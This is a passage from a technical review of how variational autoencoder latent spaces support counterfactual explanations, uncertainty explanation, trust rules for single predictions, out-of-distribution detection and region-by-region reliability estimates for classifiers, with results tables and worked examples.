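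Calibration can also keep the search away from misleading gradients. In *Training calibration-based counterfactual explainers for deep learning models in medical image analysis*, Thiagarajan, Thopalli and colleagues (2022) also train the predictor on latent variables (100 for chest X-rays), and have it output an uncertainty interval that the search takes into account. As they moved X-rays from "normal" towards "abnormal", the lungs became more opaque, as they do in pneumonia. The changes stayed mostly in the chest, which suggests that this predictor hadn't learned to use the background or scanner marks.

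### From VAEs to diffusion models

VAEs have become less popular for this task because they produce blurry images. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) describes diffusion models as the standard generator for visual counterfactuals, because they produce sharp images and train stably. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from an image in many small steps. To get a counterfactual, one adds noise to the original image, and the model removes it while the classifier's gradient steers each step towards the desired class.

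In *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, Luu, Le and colleagues (2025) first find the region of the image that matters for the prediction, then combine a pruned version of the classifier's gradient with a latent diffusion model. The method is meant to work for ordinary classifiers, whose gradients often produce invisible changes to the image, without help from a second, more robust classifier. Other recent methods use different generators, such as flow matching in *LeapFactual* (2025) and generative foundation models in *SCE-LITE-HQ* (2026).

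In *Tabular diffusion counterfactual explanations*, Zhang, Barr and Paisley (2026) object that searching a VAE's latent space is slow and that the decoder adds its own uncertainty. Their diffusion model for tabular data works on the original features and uses a smooth approximation for categories such as marital status, so that the classifier's gradient can act on them. On credit and other data sets, it outperformed popular baseline methods on measures such as validity (whether the prediction changes) and stability.

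A sharper picture is easier to judge but not necessarily a more faithful explanation, because a generator that makes every image realistic may add changes that weren't needed to alter the classifier's prediction. An ordinary diffusion model also lacks the small set of axes needed for a traversal. It can show how one X-ray would have to change, but to learn which factors matter across thousands of X-rays, someone has to compare the counterfactuals to find what they have in common. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026) combines a diffusion model with disentangled factors, which could recover some of the advantage of having such axes.

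### Explaining why a classifier is uncertain

The same search can look for an input on which the model would be more certain, instead of one with a different label. Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *Getting a CLUE*, minimise

$$\min_z\; \mathcal{H}\left(y\,|\,G(z)\right) + d\left(x,\, G(z)\right)$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the uncertainty of the prediction and $d$ the distance from the original. For a classifier, $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy of the class probabilities. With two classes it is 0.69 nats at probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and 0.20 at 0.95 and 0.05. A change that achieves this reduction is worthwhile if it adds less than 0.49 to the distance term. The differences between the original and the result then point to the features that made the model uncertain.

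The method, called CLUE, is designed for Bayesian neural networks, which average their predictions over many plausible sets of weights. Comparing these predictions can separate two sources of uncertainty. If every set of weights gives a digit a 0.5 probability of being a 4, the digit itself is ambiguous. If half of them give 0.99 and the other half 0.01, the training data probably contained too few digits of that kind.

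Antorán and colleagues tested whether CLUE helps people predict the model's behaviour. Participants saw one case where the model was uncertain and a similar one where it was certain, then predicted whether it would be certain about a new case. The cases came from data on law students and criminal defendants. Each group had ten machine learning graduate students, who each answered 18 questions.

| Source of the "certain" case | Correct answers (%) |
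|---|---|
| CLUE | 82.2 |
| Chosen by a person | 62.2 |
| Chosen at random | 61.7 |
| One step along the gradient in the input space | 52.8 |

The advantage is large, but it may depend on the study's design. In an earlier workshop version, Antorán and colleagues showed people several cases at once from the same two data sets, and students got 67% right with CLUE and 61% without it.

The workshop version also included a test in which the cause of the model's uncertainty was known. Antorán and colleagues removed 520 sevens with a dash through the stem from the training data, along with fours that had a closed, triangular top. The model became uncertain about such digits. Students who saw CLUE's changes predicted the model's uncertainty correctly 88% of the time, compared with 67% for those who didn't, though each group had only five people.

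One uncertain input can have many such explanations. A later paper, *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021), generates a varied set of them within a fixed distance in the latent space, and also a summary for whole groups of inputs.

CLUE can give misleading explanations when the VAE is too small. A small VAE tends to redraw an unusual digit as a typical one, which lowers the model's uncertainty before the search begins. The explanation then highlights whatever the VAE couldn't reproduce. Antorán and colleagues saw this with digits, and with the data on defendants when the VAE had fewer than five latent variables. If the model's uncertainty on the original input differs a lot from its uncertainty on the plain reconstruction, the VAE has already removed part of what made the model uncertain.

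## Deciding whether to trust a single prediction

Someone with an X-ray and a classifier's prediction for it has to decide whether to act on the prediction. A trust rule automates this decision by either accepting the prediction or sending the input to a person or a slower test. The simplest rule accepts a prediction when its softmax confidence is above a threshold, so a rule that needs a VAE should do better than that.

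A VAE could help identify unreliable predictions that a confidence threshold would miss. A threshold suits doubtful cases, such as a digit halfway between a 4 and a 9. But a digit classifier has to divide its probability among ten digits even when the picture shows a shoe, and it may give one of them 0.99. With a VAE trained on digits, we can also check where the shoe lands among the encoded training images and how well the decoder reproduces it.

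### The epistemic classifier

*Justification-Based Reliability in Machine Learning* (Virani, Iyer and Yang, 2019) introduced the epistemic classifier, which draws on the philosophical theory that knowledge is justified true belief. The classifier's prediction is the belief, and similar training examples provide the justification. Virani and colleagues search for these examples in several layers of an ordinary network, whereas Bhushan and colleagues search only in the latent space of their jointly trained model and also check the reconstruction.

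Their rule has four steps:

1. Classify the input and encode it, keeping the 16 latent means.
2. Find the $k$ training examples whose latent means are nearest, and collect their labels in a set $S$.
3. Decode the latent point and compare the result with the input, using both the mean squared error and a measure based on structural similarity (SSIM), which compares local brightness, contrast and pattern. If either error is above its threshold, the reconstruction is bad.
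4. Form the justification set $J$ and compare it with the predicted class $y$.

$$J = \begin{cases} S & \text{if the reconstruction is good} \\ S \cup \{\phi\} & \text{if it is bad} \end{cases}$$

The dummy element $\phi$ stands for no class. The output is "I know" if $J$ contains only $y$, "I may know" if it contains $y$ and something else, and "I don't know" if it doesn't contain $y$. Only "I know" counts as accepting the prediction.

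Here are some invented inputs with $k = 10$:

| Input | Prediction | Labels of the ten neighbours | Reconstruction | $J$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clear 7 | 7 | Ten 7s | Good | {7} | I know |
| A 9 with a gap at the top | 9 | Seven 9s, three 4s | Good | {4, 9} | I may know |
| A 1 with a long flag | 1 | Ten 7s | Good | {7} | I don't know |
| The clear 7 with a smudge | 7 | Ten 7s | Bad | {7, $\phi$} | I may know |

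The smudge doesn't change the prediction or the neighbours, but the decoder can't reconstruct it, so $\phi$ is added to the set and the result changes from "I know" to "I may know". A bad reconstruction alone can never produce "I don't know", because the predicted class stays in the set.

A single neighbour with a different label is enough to prevent "I know", even if all the others agree, so a larger $k$ makes the rule stricter. If each neighbour had an independent 1% chance of having a different label, ten neighbours would all agree about 90% of the time, but fifty would all agree only about 61% of the time.

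"I don't know" also means something different here than it could in the original method. Virani and colleagues could collect all training examples within a fixed distance of the input, so an input far from all of them had no neighbours and got "I don't know". A search for the $k$ nearest examples always returns $k$ of them, however far away they are, a drawback that Virani and colleagues point out. So if a shoe's ten nearest neighbours are all 1s and the classifier predicts a 1, only the reconstruction check can prevent the output "I know". If the check works, the output is "I may know", the same as for an ambiguous 9. An expert who receives the rejected inputs would learn more if told whether $J$ contains $\phi$.

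### Results on clean and attacked images

Bhushan and colleagues set each reconstruction threshold at a percentile of the errors on a validation set. They used $k = 10$ with the 99th percentile for MNIST, $k = 50$ with the 90th for Fashion-MNIST, and $k = 50$ with the 70th for traffic signs. For comparison, they set a threshold on the same model's softmax confidence that accepted about as many clean images as the full rule.

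They also tested adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an image to cause a wrong prediction. The basic iterative method (BIM) makes these changes in repeated small steps along the classifier's gradient. The attack had a magnitude of 0.2 on digits whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. The table gives the acceptance rate, with the accuracy on accepted images in brackets, both in per cent.

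| Test images | Softmax threshold | Neighbours only | Reconstruction only | Full rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean | 90.9 (99.8) | 93.0 (99.8) | 98.1 (99.2) | 92.1 (99.9) |
| MNIST, BIM | 60.0 (5.4) | 43.7 (18.2) | 18.6 (48.4) | 7.1 (79.9) |
| Fashion-MNIST, clean | 71.5 (98.7) | 77.9 (98.3) | 85.3 (93.4) | 68.7 (98.5) |
| Fashion-MNIST, BIM | 67.0 (0.0) | 55.0 (0.2) | 23.8 (0.3) | 17.9 (0.3) |
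| Traffic signs, clean | 61.0 (99.9) | 89.7 (99.5) | 61.4 (98.3) | 57.3 (99.6) |
| Traffic signs, BIM | 85.4 (0.0) | 88.5 (0.0) | 7.0 (0.0) | 6.7 (0.0) |

On clean digits, the full rule is barely better than the softmax threshold. Of 10,000 test digits, it rejects about 790, of which 86.4% were classified correctly. That means it catches about 107 errors and lets about nine through, at the cost of rejecting some 680 correct predictions. The softmax threshold catches about 101 errors, lets about 18 through and rejects some 810 correct predictions. (Rounding in the published figures makes the smallest counts uncertain.)

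The difference is large on attacked digits, where the softmax threshold accepted 60.0% and the full rule accepted 7.1%. When Bhushan and colleagues combined the clean digits with an attacked copy of each, the softmax threshold accepted 73% with an accuracy of 0.68, and the full rule accepted 53% with an accuracy of 0.99. Averaging the separate acceptance rates for clean and attacked digits would give about 75% and 50%, a small discrepancy that they don't explain.

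On the traffic signs, the neighbour check does little to reject attacked images. Used alone, it accepts 88.5% of them, and every accepted prediction is wrong. The attack probably moves the latent point into another class's cluster, where all the neighbours agree with the wrong prediction. The decoder then produces an image unlike the input, and the reconstruction check detects the difference. On Fashion-MNIST, the full rule still accepts 17.9% of the attacked images, nearly all of them misclassified.

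The full rule accepts only 57.3% of clean traffic signs, and 95.2% of the predictions it rejects are correct. Most of these rejections result from the two limits, which are each set at the 70th percentile and so each reject about 30% of ordinary images. The neighbour check alone accepts 89.7% of the clean signs at almost the same accuracy, so without attacks, adding the reconstruction check lowers acceptance by 32 points and raises accuracy by 0.1 points.

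The rule also rejects many noisy pictures that the classifier gets right. With random noise of up to 0.1 on every pixel, the classifier was still right on about 77% of the Fashion-MNIST pictures, but the rule accepted only 12.8% of them. Bhushan and colleagues attribute this to their VAE's smooth images, which score badly on structural similarity when the input is grainy.

Bhushan and colleagues did not test an attacker who targets both the classifier and the decoder. BIM followed only the classifier's gradient, so the attack did nothing to keep the reconstruction error low. They argue that the neighbour search makes an attack harder because it has no gradient. But an attacker could use the encoder's gradient to move the image towards the latent position of a real training image of the wrong class, where the search would return the neighbours the attacker needs. The changed image would also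 have to resemble the decoder's output at that position, which may be hard to achieve with small changes. Until somebody tests this attack, the 7.1% figure applies only to attackers who don't know about the second check.

### Softmax confidence is hard to beat on ordinary inputs

A recent experiment supports the impression that distances add little when the inputs are familiar. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained one classifier on CIFAR-10 photographs, without a VAE, and compared ways of ranking its predictions from most to least reliable. Distance was measured from an image's features in the last hidden layer to the centre of its predicted class. Softmax confidence separated right from wrong predictions with an AUC of 0.923, and distance with 0.822. Combining confidence, entropy and distance gave 0.881, lower than confidence alone. The results come from one training run with a deliberately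 simple distance, and the experiment included no unfamiliar or damaged images, where one would expect distance to help.

Gogulapati also chose the thresholds with a method that can be used with any trust rule. The aim is to certify, with 95% confidence, that at most 5% of accepted predictions are wrong. If the true error rate were 5%, the chance of seeing no error among $m$ accepted images would be $0.95^m$, so 59 accepted images without an error are enough for one threshold fixed in advance. The study compared 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size. To correct for this many tests, each combination had to pass at a level of 0.05/315, which takes at least 171 accepted images without an error.

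For this step, 250 labelled images were too few to certify either distance or the combined score. With 1,000, entropy accepted 84.8% of the test images with 2.1% errors, and the combined score accepted 80.6% with 2.2%. The guarantee holds only if future inputs come from the same population as the labelled ones. Bhushan and colleagues' rule has no such guarantee, but checking its accepted predictions on a fresh labelled sample could add one.

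### A monitor based on latent density

Byun and Rayadurgam (2020), in *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance*, use the latent position alone. For a VAE with $\kappa$ latent variables, their monitor computes

$$\text{conf}(z) = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{\kappa} e^{-z_i^2/2}\right)^{1/\kappa} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\kappa}\sum_{i=1}^{\kappa} z_i^2\right)$$

This score is the density of the standard Gaussian prior at $z$, rescaled to be 1 at the origin. Taking the $\kappa$-th root keeps the score from shrinking as $\kappa$ grows. The score is 0.61 if every latent value is 1 or −1, and 0.01 if every value is 3 or −3.

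The root also dilutes a large deviation in a single latent variable. Suppose one variable is 4 and all the others are ±1. With two variables the score is 0.014, but with 16 it is 0.38, which is not very low. A factor far outside its usual range, such as brightness at night, may therefore go unnoticed among 15 normal ones.

A score near 1 is not a good sign either. For 16 variables, about two thirds of random draws from the prior score between 0.51 and 0.72, and fewer than one in 2,000 score above 0.9. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) explains why: a Gaussian in $d$ dimensions is densest at its centre, but when $d$ is large, nearly all its probability lies in a thin shell about $\sqrt{d}$ from the centre. The centre can also lie on the boundary between classes. In the two-class model of *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces* with $k = 4$, the midpoint decodes to a blend of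 the two images and scores 1, while the class centres score 0.67.

Byun and Rayadurgam tried the monitor in a prototype that steers an aircraft as it taxis. They show its scores for four views: a normal stretch of runway, the runway's end, its edge, and a patch with skid marks. The scores roughly followed how common each kind of view was in the training data. The monitor ran in real time. They don't report how often it missed a wrong prediction or raised a false alarm, and they list finding ways to evaluate it as future work. The formula doesn't involve the classifier, so a common kind of input scores well even if the classifier always gets it wrong.

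### Multiplying two probabilities

Pohland and Tomlin (2024), in *PaRCE*, combine the classifier's confidence with familiarity in one number. They start from the observation that a classifier's probabilities apply only to inputs from the distribution it was trained on. If $D$ means that the input comes from that distribution, then

$$P(\text{correct} \mid x) \;\ge\; P(\text{correct} \mid x, D)\; P(D \mid x)$$

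The softmax confidence serves as the first factor on the right. For the second, they train an autoencoder on the same images as the classifier. It is a plain autoencoder, not a VAE, and its encoder has the same architecture as the classifier. On images held back from training, they measure the mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$ of the reconstruction error for each class $c$. The score for an input with reconstruction error $\ell$ is

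$$\hat\rho = p_{\hat c}\,\sum_c p_c\left[1 - \Phi\left(\frac{\ell - 2\mu_c}{\sigma_c} - z\right)\right]$$

where $p_c$ is the softmax output for class $c$, $\hat c$ is the predicted class and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. Here $z$ is not a latent point but a single number that moves the cut-off.

Suppose the confidence is 0.95, every class has a mean error of 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and $z = 0$. An image with an error of 10 then keeps a score of 0.95. At an error of 20 the score is 0.48, and at 24 it is 0.02.

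Pohland and Tomlin choose $z$ so that the average score on the held-back images equals the classifier's accuracy on them. If the classifier is overconfident, this choice lowers the estimated familiarity of even ordinary images. If it is underconfident, like the newer image classifiers that Hekler and colleagues tested, no value of $z$ can raise the average score to the accuracy, because the familiarity factor can't exceed 1.

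They tested the score on simulated and real scenes relevant to a mobile robot. Each set of unfamiliar images showed something absent from training: buildings on the moon, a 20 km/h sign, or the area around a pavilion in a park. The table gives the AUCs.

| Test | Softmax | Nearest neighbours | PaRCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon: correct against wrong | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Moon: correct against unfamiliar | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
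| Speed signs: correct against wrong | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Speed signs: correct against unfamiliar | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Park: correct against wrong | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Park: correct against unfamiliar | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

PaRCE is very good at recognising the unfamiliar moon and park scenes. It is no better than softmax at finding ordinary mistakes, and in the park it is close to guessing at this task. On the speed signs its results match softmax's, so the reconstruction error seems to have added nothing, possibly because an autoencoder that has learned to reconstruct 30 and 50 signs can also reconstruct a 20 sign.

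Pohland and Tomlin also changed the brightness, contrast, saturation, pixelation and noise of familiar images. On all three data sets, PaRCE was the best of the twelve methods compared at separating changes that left accuracy high from those that made it low, with AUCs of 0.83 to 0.87. This is probably the most useful result for someone whose images may degrade in use, for example because the camera gets dirty.

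### When a score can be read as a probability

PaRCE's scores range from 0 to 1 and look like probabilities of being right, but the calibration sets only their average over familiar images and doesn't constrain them on unfamiliar ones. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) warns against treating reconstruction error as a calibrated probability of abnormality, since a capable autoencoder can reproduce abnormal inputs well. Byun and Rayadurgam's score isn't calibrated, and "I know" has no number attached.

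One could check the calibration of any of these scores as one does for softmax confidence. *Extending confidence calibration to generalised measures of variation* (2026) extends the expected calibration error to other measures of how spread out a predicted distribution is, with confidence as a special case.

*Variational Autoencoder for Calibration* (Barrett, Mishra and Mwangama, 2025) is about calibrating gas sensors, not classifiers, so it is no evidence that a VAE improves a classifier's confidence. The network takes the readings of four cheap sensors and learns a single latent variable that matches the reading of a reference instrument, while the decoder reproduces the four inputs. Barrett et al. set the weight of the KL term to 0 because the term made the results worse, which removes much of what makes the network a VAE. For carbon monoxide, the mean absolute error was 0.29, about the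 same as the best earlier method on those data.

### High likelihood for the wrong images

Using a VAE's estimate of $\log p(x)$ to reject unfamiliar inputs can fail badly, because the model may not give them low values. Many people had expected this approach to work. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained three kinds of generative model, including a VAE, on the CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles. All three gave higher likelihoods to the SVHN images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images.

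The effect can be measured exactly in Glow, a normalising flow, which is a type of model that computes likelihoods without approximation. Glow trained on CIFAR-10 needed 3.46 bits per pixel value for CIFAR-10 test images and 2.39 for house numbers, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. The difference is about 3,300 bits over the 3,072 values in an image. A model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images.

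Their analysis of flows attributes the effect partly to the variance of the data, which a Gaussian example can illustrate. In this example, familiar inputs have a standard deviation of 1 on each of 16 axes, and unfamiliar ones have the same centre but a standard deviation of 0.5. A Gaussian model that fits the familiar inputs exactly still gives the unfamiliar ones an average log-density 6 nats higher. Byun and Rayadurgam's score has the same weakness. If these were latent values, typical familiar inputs would score about 0.61 and typical unfamiliar ones about 0.88.

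A better model wouldn't necessarily help. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) cites work showing that the problem can arise even when the model estimates the familiar distribution perfectly. Density depends on the coordinates used to describe the data. Stretching part of a scale tenfold loses no information but makes the density there ten times lower, so the choice of coordinates can determine which inputs look improbable.

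### Replies to the objection

One option is to reject inputs whose likelihood is too high as well as those whose likelihood is too low. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, compare an input's likelihood with the range of likelihoods for familiar inputs. This method caught several of the cases they had reported earlier. It can't work when familiar and unfamiliar inputs have similar likelihoods.

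Another explanation is that house numbers on plain backgrounds are simple images. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) found that likelihood rises as images get simpler, and proposed a score that corrects the likelihood for an estimate of the image's complexity, such as its size after lossless compression. Other methods compare two generative models, or several copies of one. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) criticizes all of these methods for reducing the model to one or a few numbers derived from the likelihood. Its method keeps more detail, but it works on batches of inputs, not single ones.

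Glazunov and Zarras (2023), in *Vacant Holes for Unsupervised Detection of the Outliers in Compact Latent Representation*, limit how far a VAE's encoder can spread its outputs by bounding how much a change in the image can move the latent point. Without this limit, unfamiliar inputs could land almost anywhere in the latent space, near the familiar data or as far as seven standard deviations out. With it, they have to share the space with familiar inputs, and they tend to land in holes, where the prior is dense but few training images are encoded. In a small demonstration, a VAE trained only on 0s and 1s put most 9s in the gap between the two clusters.

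The decoder changes quickly in a hole, so a hole can be detected by sampling several latent points from the encoder's distribution for the input, computing $\log p(x|z)$ for each, and taking the standard deviation. If it is high, the input is probably in a hole. Detection got worse when the decoder was forced to change more smoothly, which supports the idea that the method works by picking up these quick changes.

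The table shows their AUCs for separating familiar from unfamiliar images. The entropy score uses a Bayesian version of the VAE.

| Score | MNIST against Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST against MNIST | CIFAR-10 against SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Typicality | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Input complexity | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Entropy | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| Hole score | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

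(The VAE learned from the first data set in each pair.)

An AUC of 0.00 means that the complexity score ranked practically every picture of clothing as more familiar than every digit. Tests on only the other two pairs would have made the score look excellent. The hole score does well on all three, but these are only three pairs of very different data sets. The method also needs the specially constrained encoder, so one can't apply it directly to an existing VAE.

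The finding is a problem for the latent-density monitor, because holes are by definition places where the prior is dense, so the monitor gives high scores to any unfamiliar inputs that land in them. Nearest neighbours should work better, since an input between two clusters often has neighbours from both. But rare kinds of familiar input can also end up between classes, so a hole detector may reject them too. Glazunov (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Learning*, finds that adversarial images also tend to land in holes, and uses this to tell familiar, unfamiliar and attacked inputs apart.

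### Unfamiliar images that the decoder reproduces well

Reconstruction error can also mislead, because an autoencoder may accurately reconstruct points far from its training data. Bouman and Heskes (2025) give a simple example in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*. Suppose every training point lies on the diagonal line where both coordinates are equal, between (0, 0) and (1, 1). A linear autoencoder with one latent variable learns to project points onto that line, so it reproduces (100, 100) perfectly, even though that point is far from all the training data. Networks with the common ReLU activation function can behave the same way, because they often become linear beyond the edge of the data.

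They found the same thing in a convolutional autoencoder with two latent variables, trained on the digits 4, 5 and 7. They searched its latent space and found an image that resembled none of the three digits but had a reconstruction error of 0.014. The lowest error for any training digit was 8.47. An autoencoder trained on 0s and 1s reproduced a mixture of the two with an error of 0.022, while the lowest error for a training digit was 1.61.

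Bouman and Heskes constructed these images by decoding latent points, so the images don't show how often such inputs occur in practice. They also used plain autoencoders, and the KL term of a VAE may change where the problem occurs. The problem is hard to rule out by testing because it didn't appear in every run, and in some runs the region of low error vanished after one pass through the training data and came back later. They recommend searching the latent space of any autoencoder for such images before relying on it, which takes little computation in two dimensions but requires optimisation in more.

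Bhushan and colleagues' rule should have little trouble with the mixture of a 0 and a 1, because the mixture's neighbours would probably include both digits. An image beyond the outer edge of one cluster is more dangerous, because its neighbours would all have the same label, and if the decoder reproduced the image well, the rule would output "I know".

*Enclosing Prototypical Variational Autoencoder for Explainable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Orglmeister, Bochinski and colleagues, 2025) combines three signals in one model: distance, likelihood and reconstruction. Its VAE learns a few prototypes, which are points in the latent space that the decoder can turn into example images, and defines the familiar region as a mixture of Gaussians around them. The paper reports better detection than earlier methods on standard benchmarks and on a large set of railway images. Combining the signals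 is sensible because each has failed on its own in a case described above, although two of them may still fail on the same input.

### Finding out what is unfamiliar

Rejecting a prediction without identifying the cause doesn't help a self-driving car choose what to do next. *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab et al., 2021) describes a simulated car that steered wrongly and hit a wall when the rain was heavier than in its steering network's training data. A monitor that identified rain as the cause could have switched to a controller that uses radar instead of the camera.

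Their detector uses a β-VAE with settings chosen to partly disentangle the latent space. It keeps the most informative latent variables and identifies which respond to which feature, such as rain or brightness. A high KL divergence from the prior on a single axis can then serve as a warning. At $\sigma = 0.5$, for example, moving the mean from 1 to 4 raises the divergence from 0.82 to 8.32 nats. Checking each axis separately avoids the dilution in Byun and Rayadurgam's average, but the warning points to the right cause only if the axis represents one feature, which unsupervised training can't guarantee.

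In *Interpretable Latent Space for Meteorological Out-of-Distribution Detection via Weak Supervision*, Das, Yuhas and colleagues (2024) use labels to tie one latent axis, chosen in advance, to the intensity of rain or darkness. They add two terms to the VAE's loss so that the position on that axis rises steadily with the intensity. Labels for 25% of the training images were enough. On images from the CARLA driving simulator, the method beat earlier ones by at least 15 points in precision and in the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of unfamiliar images found. However, somebody must choose a condition such as rain beforehand, and the axis does not flag kinds of input that nobody has labelled.

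## Estimating error rates region by region

A trust rule uses an input's latent position to accept or reject a single prediction. With enough labelled inputs, one can also use these positions to estimate how often the classifier is wrong in each part of the latent space, which gives a reliability map. This works for any classifier because it requires only the classifier's predictions, the true labels and a VAE that encodes the inputs.

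### From test images to a map

1. Encode labelled images that neither the VAE nor the classifier has trained on, and keep their latent means.
2. Divide the latent space into cells, before looking at the errors.
3. Run the classifier on the images and count the errors in each cell.
4. Calculate a confidence interval for each cell's error rate.
5. Estimate what share of the inputs in use will fall in each cell, and weight the error rates by these shares.

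Here is an invented test set of 1,000 images in three cells, with the same mix of images as the classifier will meet in use:

| Cell | Tests | Errors | Error rate (%) | 95% interval (%) | Share of use | Contribution to overall error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 7 | 1 | 0.5 to 2.0 | 0.70 | 0.7 |
| B | 250 | 10 | 4 | 2.2 to 7.2 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| C | 50 | 20 | 40 | 27.6 to 53.8 | 0.05 | 2.0 |

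The overall error is 3.7%, and over half of it comes from the smallest cell. The intervals are Wilson intervals. For an observed error rate $\hat p$ in $n$ tests, with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, the formula is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

The map depends on what the VAE encodes. If the VAE doesn't encode hairline fractures, the X-rays that show them will be scattered over many cells, and no cell will have an unusually high error rate even if the classifier misses every fracture. A cell can also straddle the boundary between two kinds of input, and its error rate then averages over inputs that may have little in common.

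### Weighting by expected use

The shares in the last step come from the operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs a classifier will receive in use. Suppose a second hospital buys the classifier, and its images fall into the three cells with shares of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.30. The expected error is then 0.50 × 0.01 + 0.20 × 0.04 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.133, or 13.3%, although the classifier is the same. The estimate is also less certain, because it now depends mostly on the 50 tests in cell C. Replacing 0.40 with the lower and upper ends of that cell's interval gives expected errors of 9.6% and 17.4%.

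This calculation assumes that each cell's error rate is the same in both hospitals. Suppose half the images in cell C come from one scanner and half from another, and the classifier gets 10% of the first half wrong and 70% of the second. The cell's error rate is then 40%, but in a hospital that has only the second scanner, it would be 70%.

*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) gives an example with real test results. GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. If 80% of a user's questions were like the first set and the rest like the second, the model would be right 83.8% of the time. That would fall to 62.3% if only 20% were like the first set. The scores come from *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), which simulated its operational profiles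 because no real usage data were available.

Even when a log of past inputs exists, it may be short. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) therefore uses the imprecise Dirichlet model, which gives a range for each cell's share of inputs. If $m$ of $M$ logged inputs fall in a cell, its expected share is between $m/(M+s)$ and $(m+s)/(M+s)$, where $s$ is the weight of prior beliefs. With $s = 2$, a cell that never occurs in a log of 100 inputs has an expected share between 0 and 2%. If the log has ten inputs, the upper limit is 17%.

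Profiles also change over time, but *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) assumes a stable profile for the classifiers it assesses. This is a strong assumption for a car that drives in all four seasons.

### The estimate by Zhao and colleagues

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, start from the probability that the classifier gets the next input wrong:

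$$\lambda = \int I(x)\,\text{Op}(x)\,dx$$

Here $I(x)$ is 1 if the classifier gets $x$ wrong and 0 otherwise, and $\text{Op}(x)$ is the density of the operational profile. (*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) defines the probability of failure in the same way.) With the input space divided into $m$ cells, this becomes

$$\lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \text{Op}_i\,\lambda_i$$

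where $\text{Op}_i$ is the operational probability of cell $i$ and $\lambda_i$ is the classifier's error rate in it. The three-cell calculation above is the same sum, but Zhao and colleagues use much smaller cells and don't count test errors in them.

The method estimates $\text{Op}_i$ by multiplying the density of inputs at the centre of the cell by the cell's volume. The density comes from kernel density estimation, which places a small Gaussian bump on every recorded input and averages the bumps. To estimate $\lambda_i$, the method draws random points from the cell, runs the classifier on them and takes the share of predictions that differ from the cell's true label. Nobody has to label the new points, because the cells are meant to be so small that every point in a cell has the same label.

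Both estimates have a variance, and the variance of the total is

$$\mathbb{V}[\lambda] = \sum_i \left(\mathbb{E}[\lambda_i]^2\,\mathbb{V}[\text{Op}_i] + \mathbb{E}[\text{Op}_i]^2\,\mathbb{V}[\lambda_i] + \mathbb{V}[\lambda_i]\,\mathbb{V}[\text{Op}_i]\right)$$

Cell C in the table has a share of 0.05, with a standard deviation of about 0.007, and an error rate of 0.40, with a standard deviation of about 0.07. Its contribution is therefore 2.0 points with a standard deviation of 0.45, and most of the variance comes from the error rate.

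The method rests on six assumptions:

- The estimates for all the cells are independent of one another.
- Inputs of different classes are always at least a certain distance apart, and one can estimate this distance from the data.
- The data set is a random sample from the operational profile.
- All the points in a small enough cell have the same true label.
- The classifier does better than random guessing in every cell.
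- Inputs are uniformly distributed within each cell.

The first assumption can't be exactly true. The shares must add up to 1, so overestimating one means underestimating others. Zhao and colleagues agree that the assumption is hard to justify, but keep it because it makes the calculation tractable.

Many cells contain no labelled data, and Zhao and colleagues label these by a majority vote of the classifier's own predictions. If there are two classes and the classifier is wrong on 90% of the points in a cell without labels, the vote picks the wrong label and the estimated error is 10%. The method is therefore weakest where a reliability map would be most useful. Zhao and colleagues recognise this and suggest paying people to label inputs from such regions, but one would first have to find them.

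### The two-dimensional example

In Zhao and colleagues' main example, a classifier labels points on a square with sides of length 1. Points of different classes were at least 0.004013 apart, so they chose cells 0.004 wide, which gives 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells. They repeated the calculation on two other synthetic data sets and, in a modified form, on two sets of images.

| Data | Cells evaluated | Test error (%) | Unweighted mean of cell errors (%) | Estimate of $\lambda$ (%) |
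|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 62,500 | 1.80 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Sparse points | 62,500 | 8.00 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Dense points | 250,000 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| MNIST | 170,000 | 2.35 | 10.66 | 3.65 |
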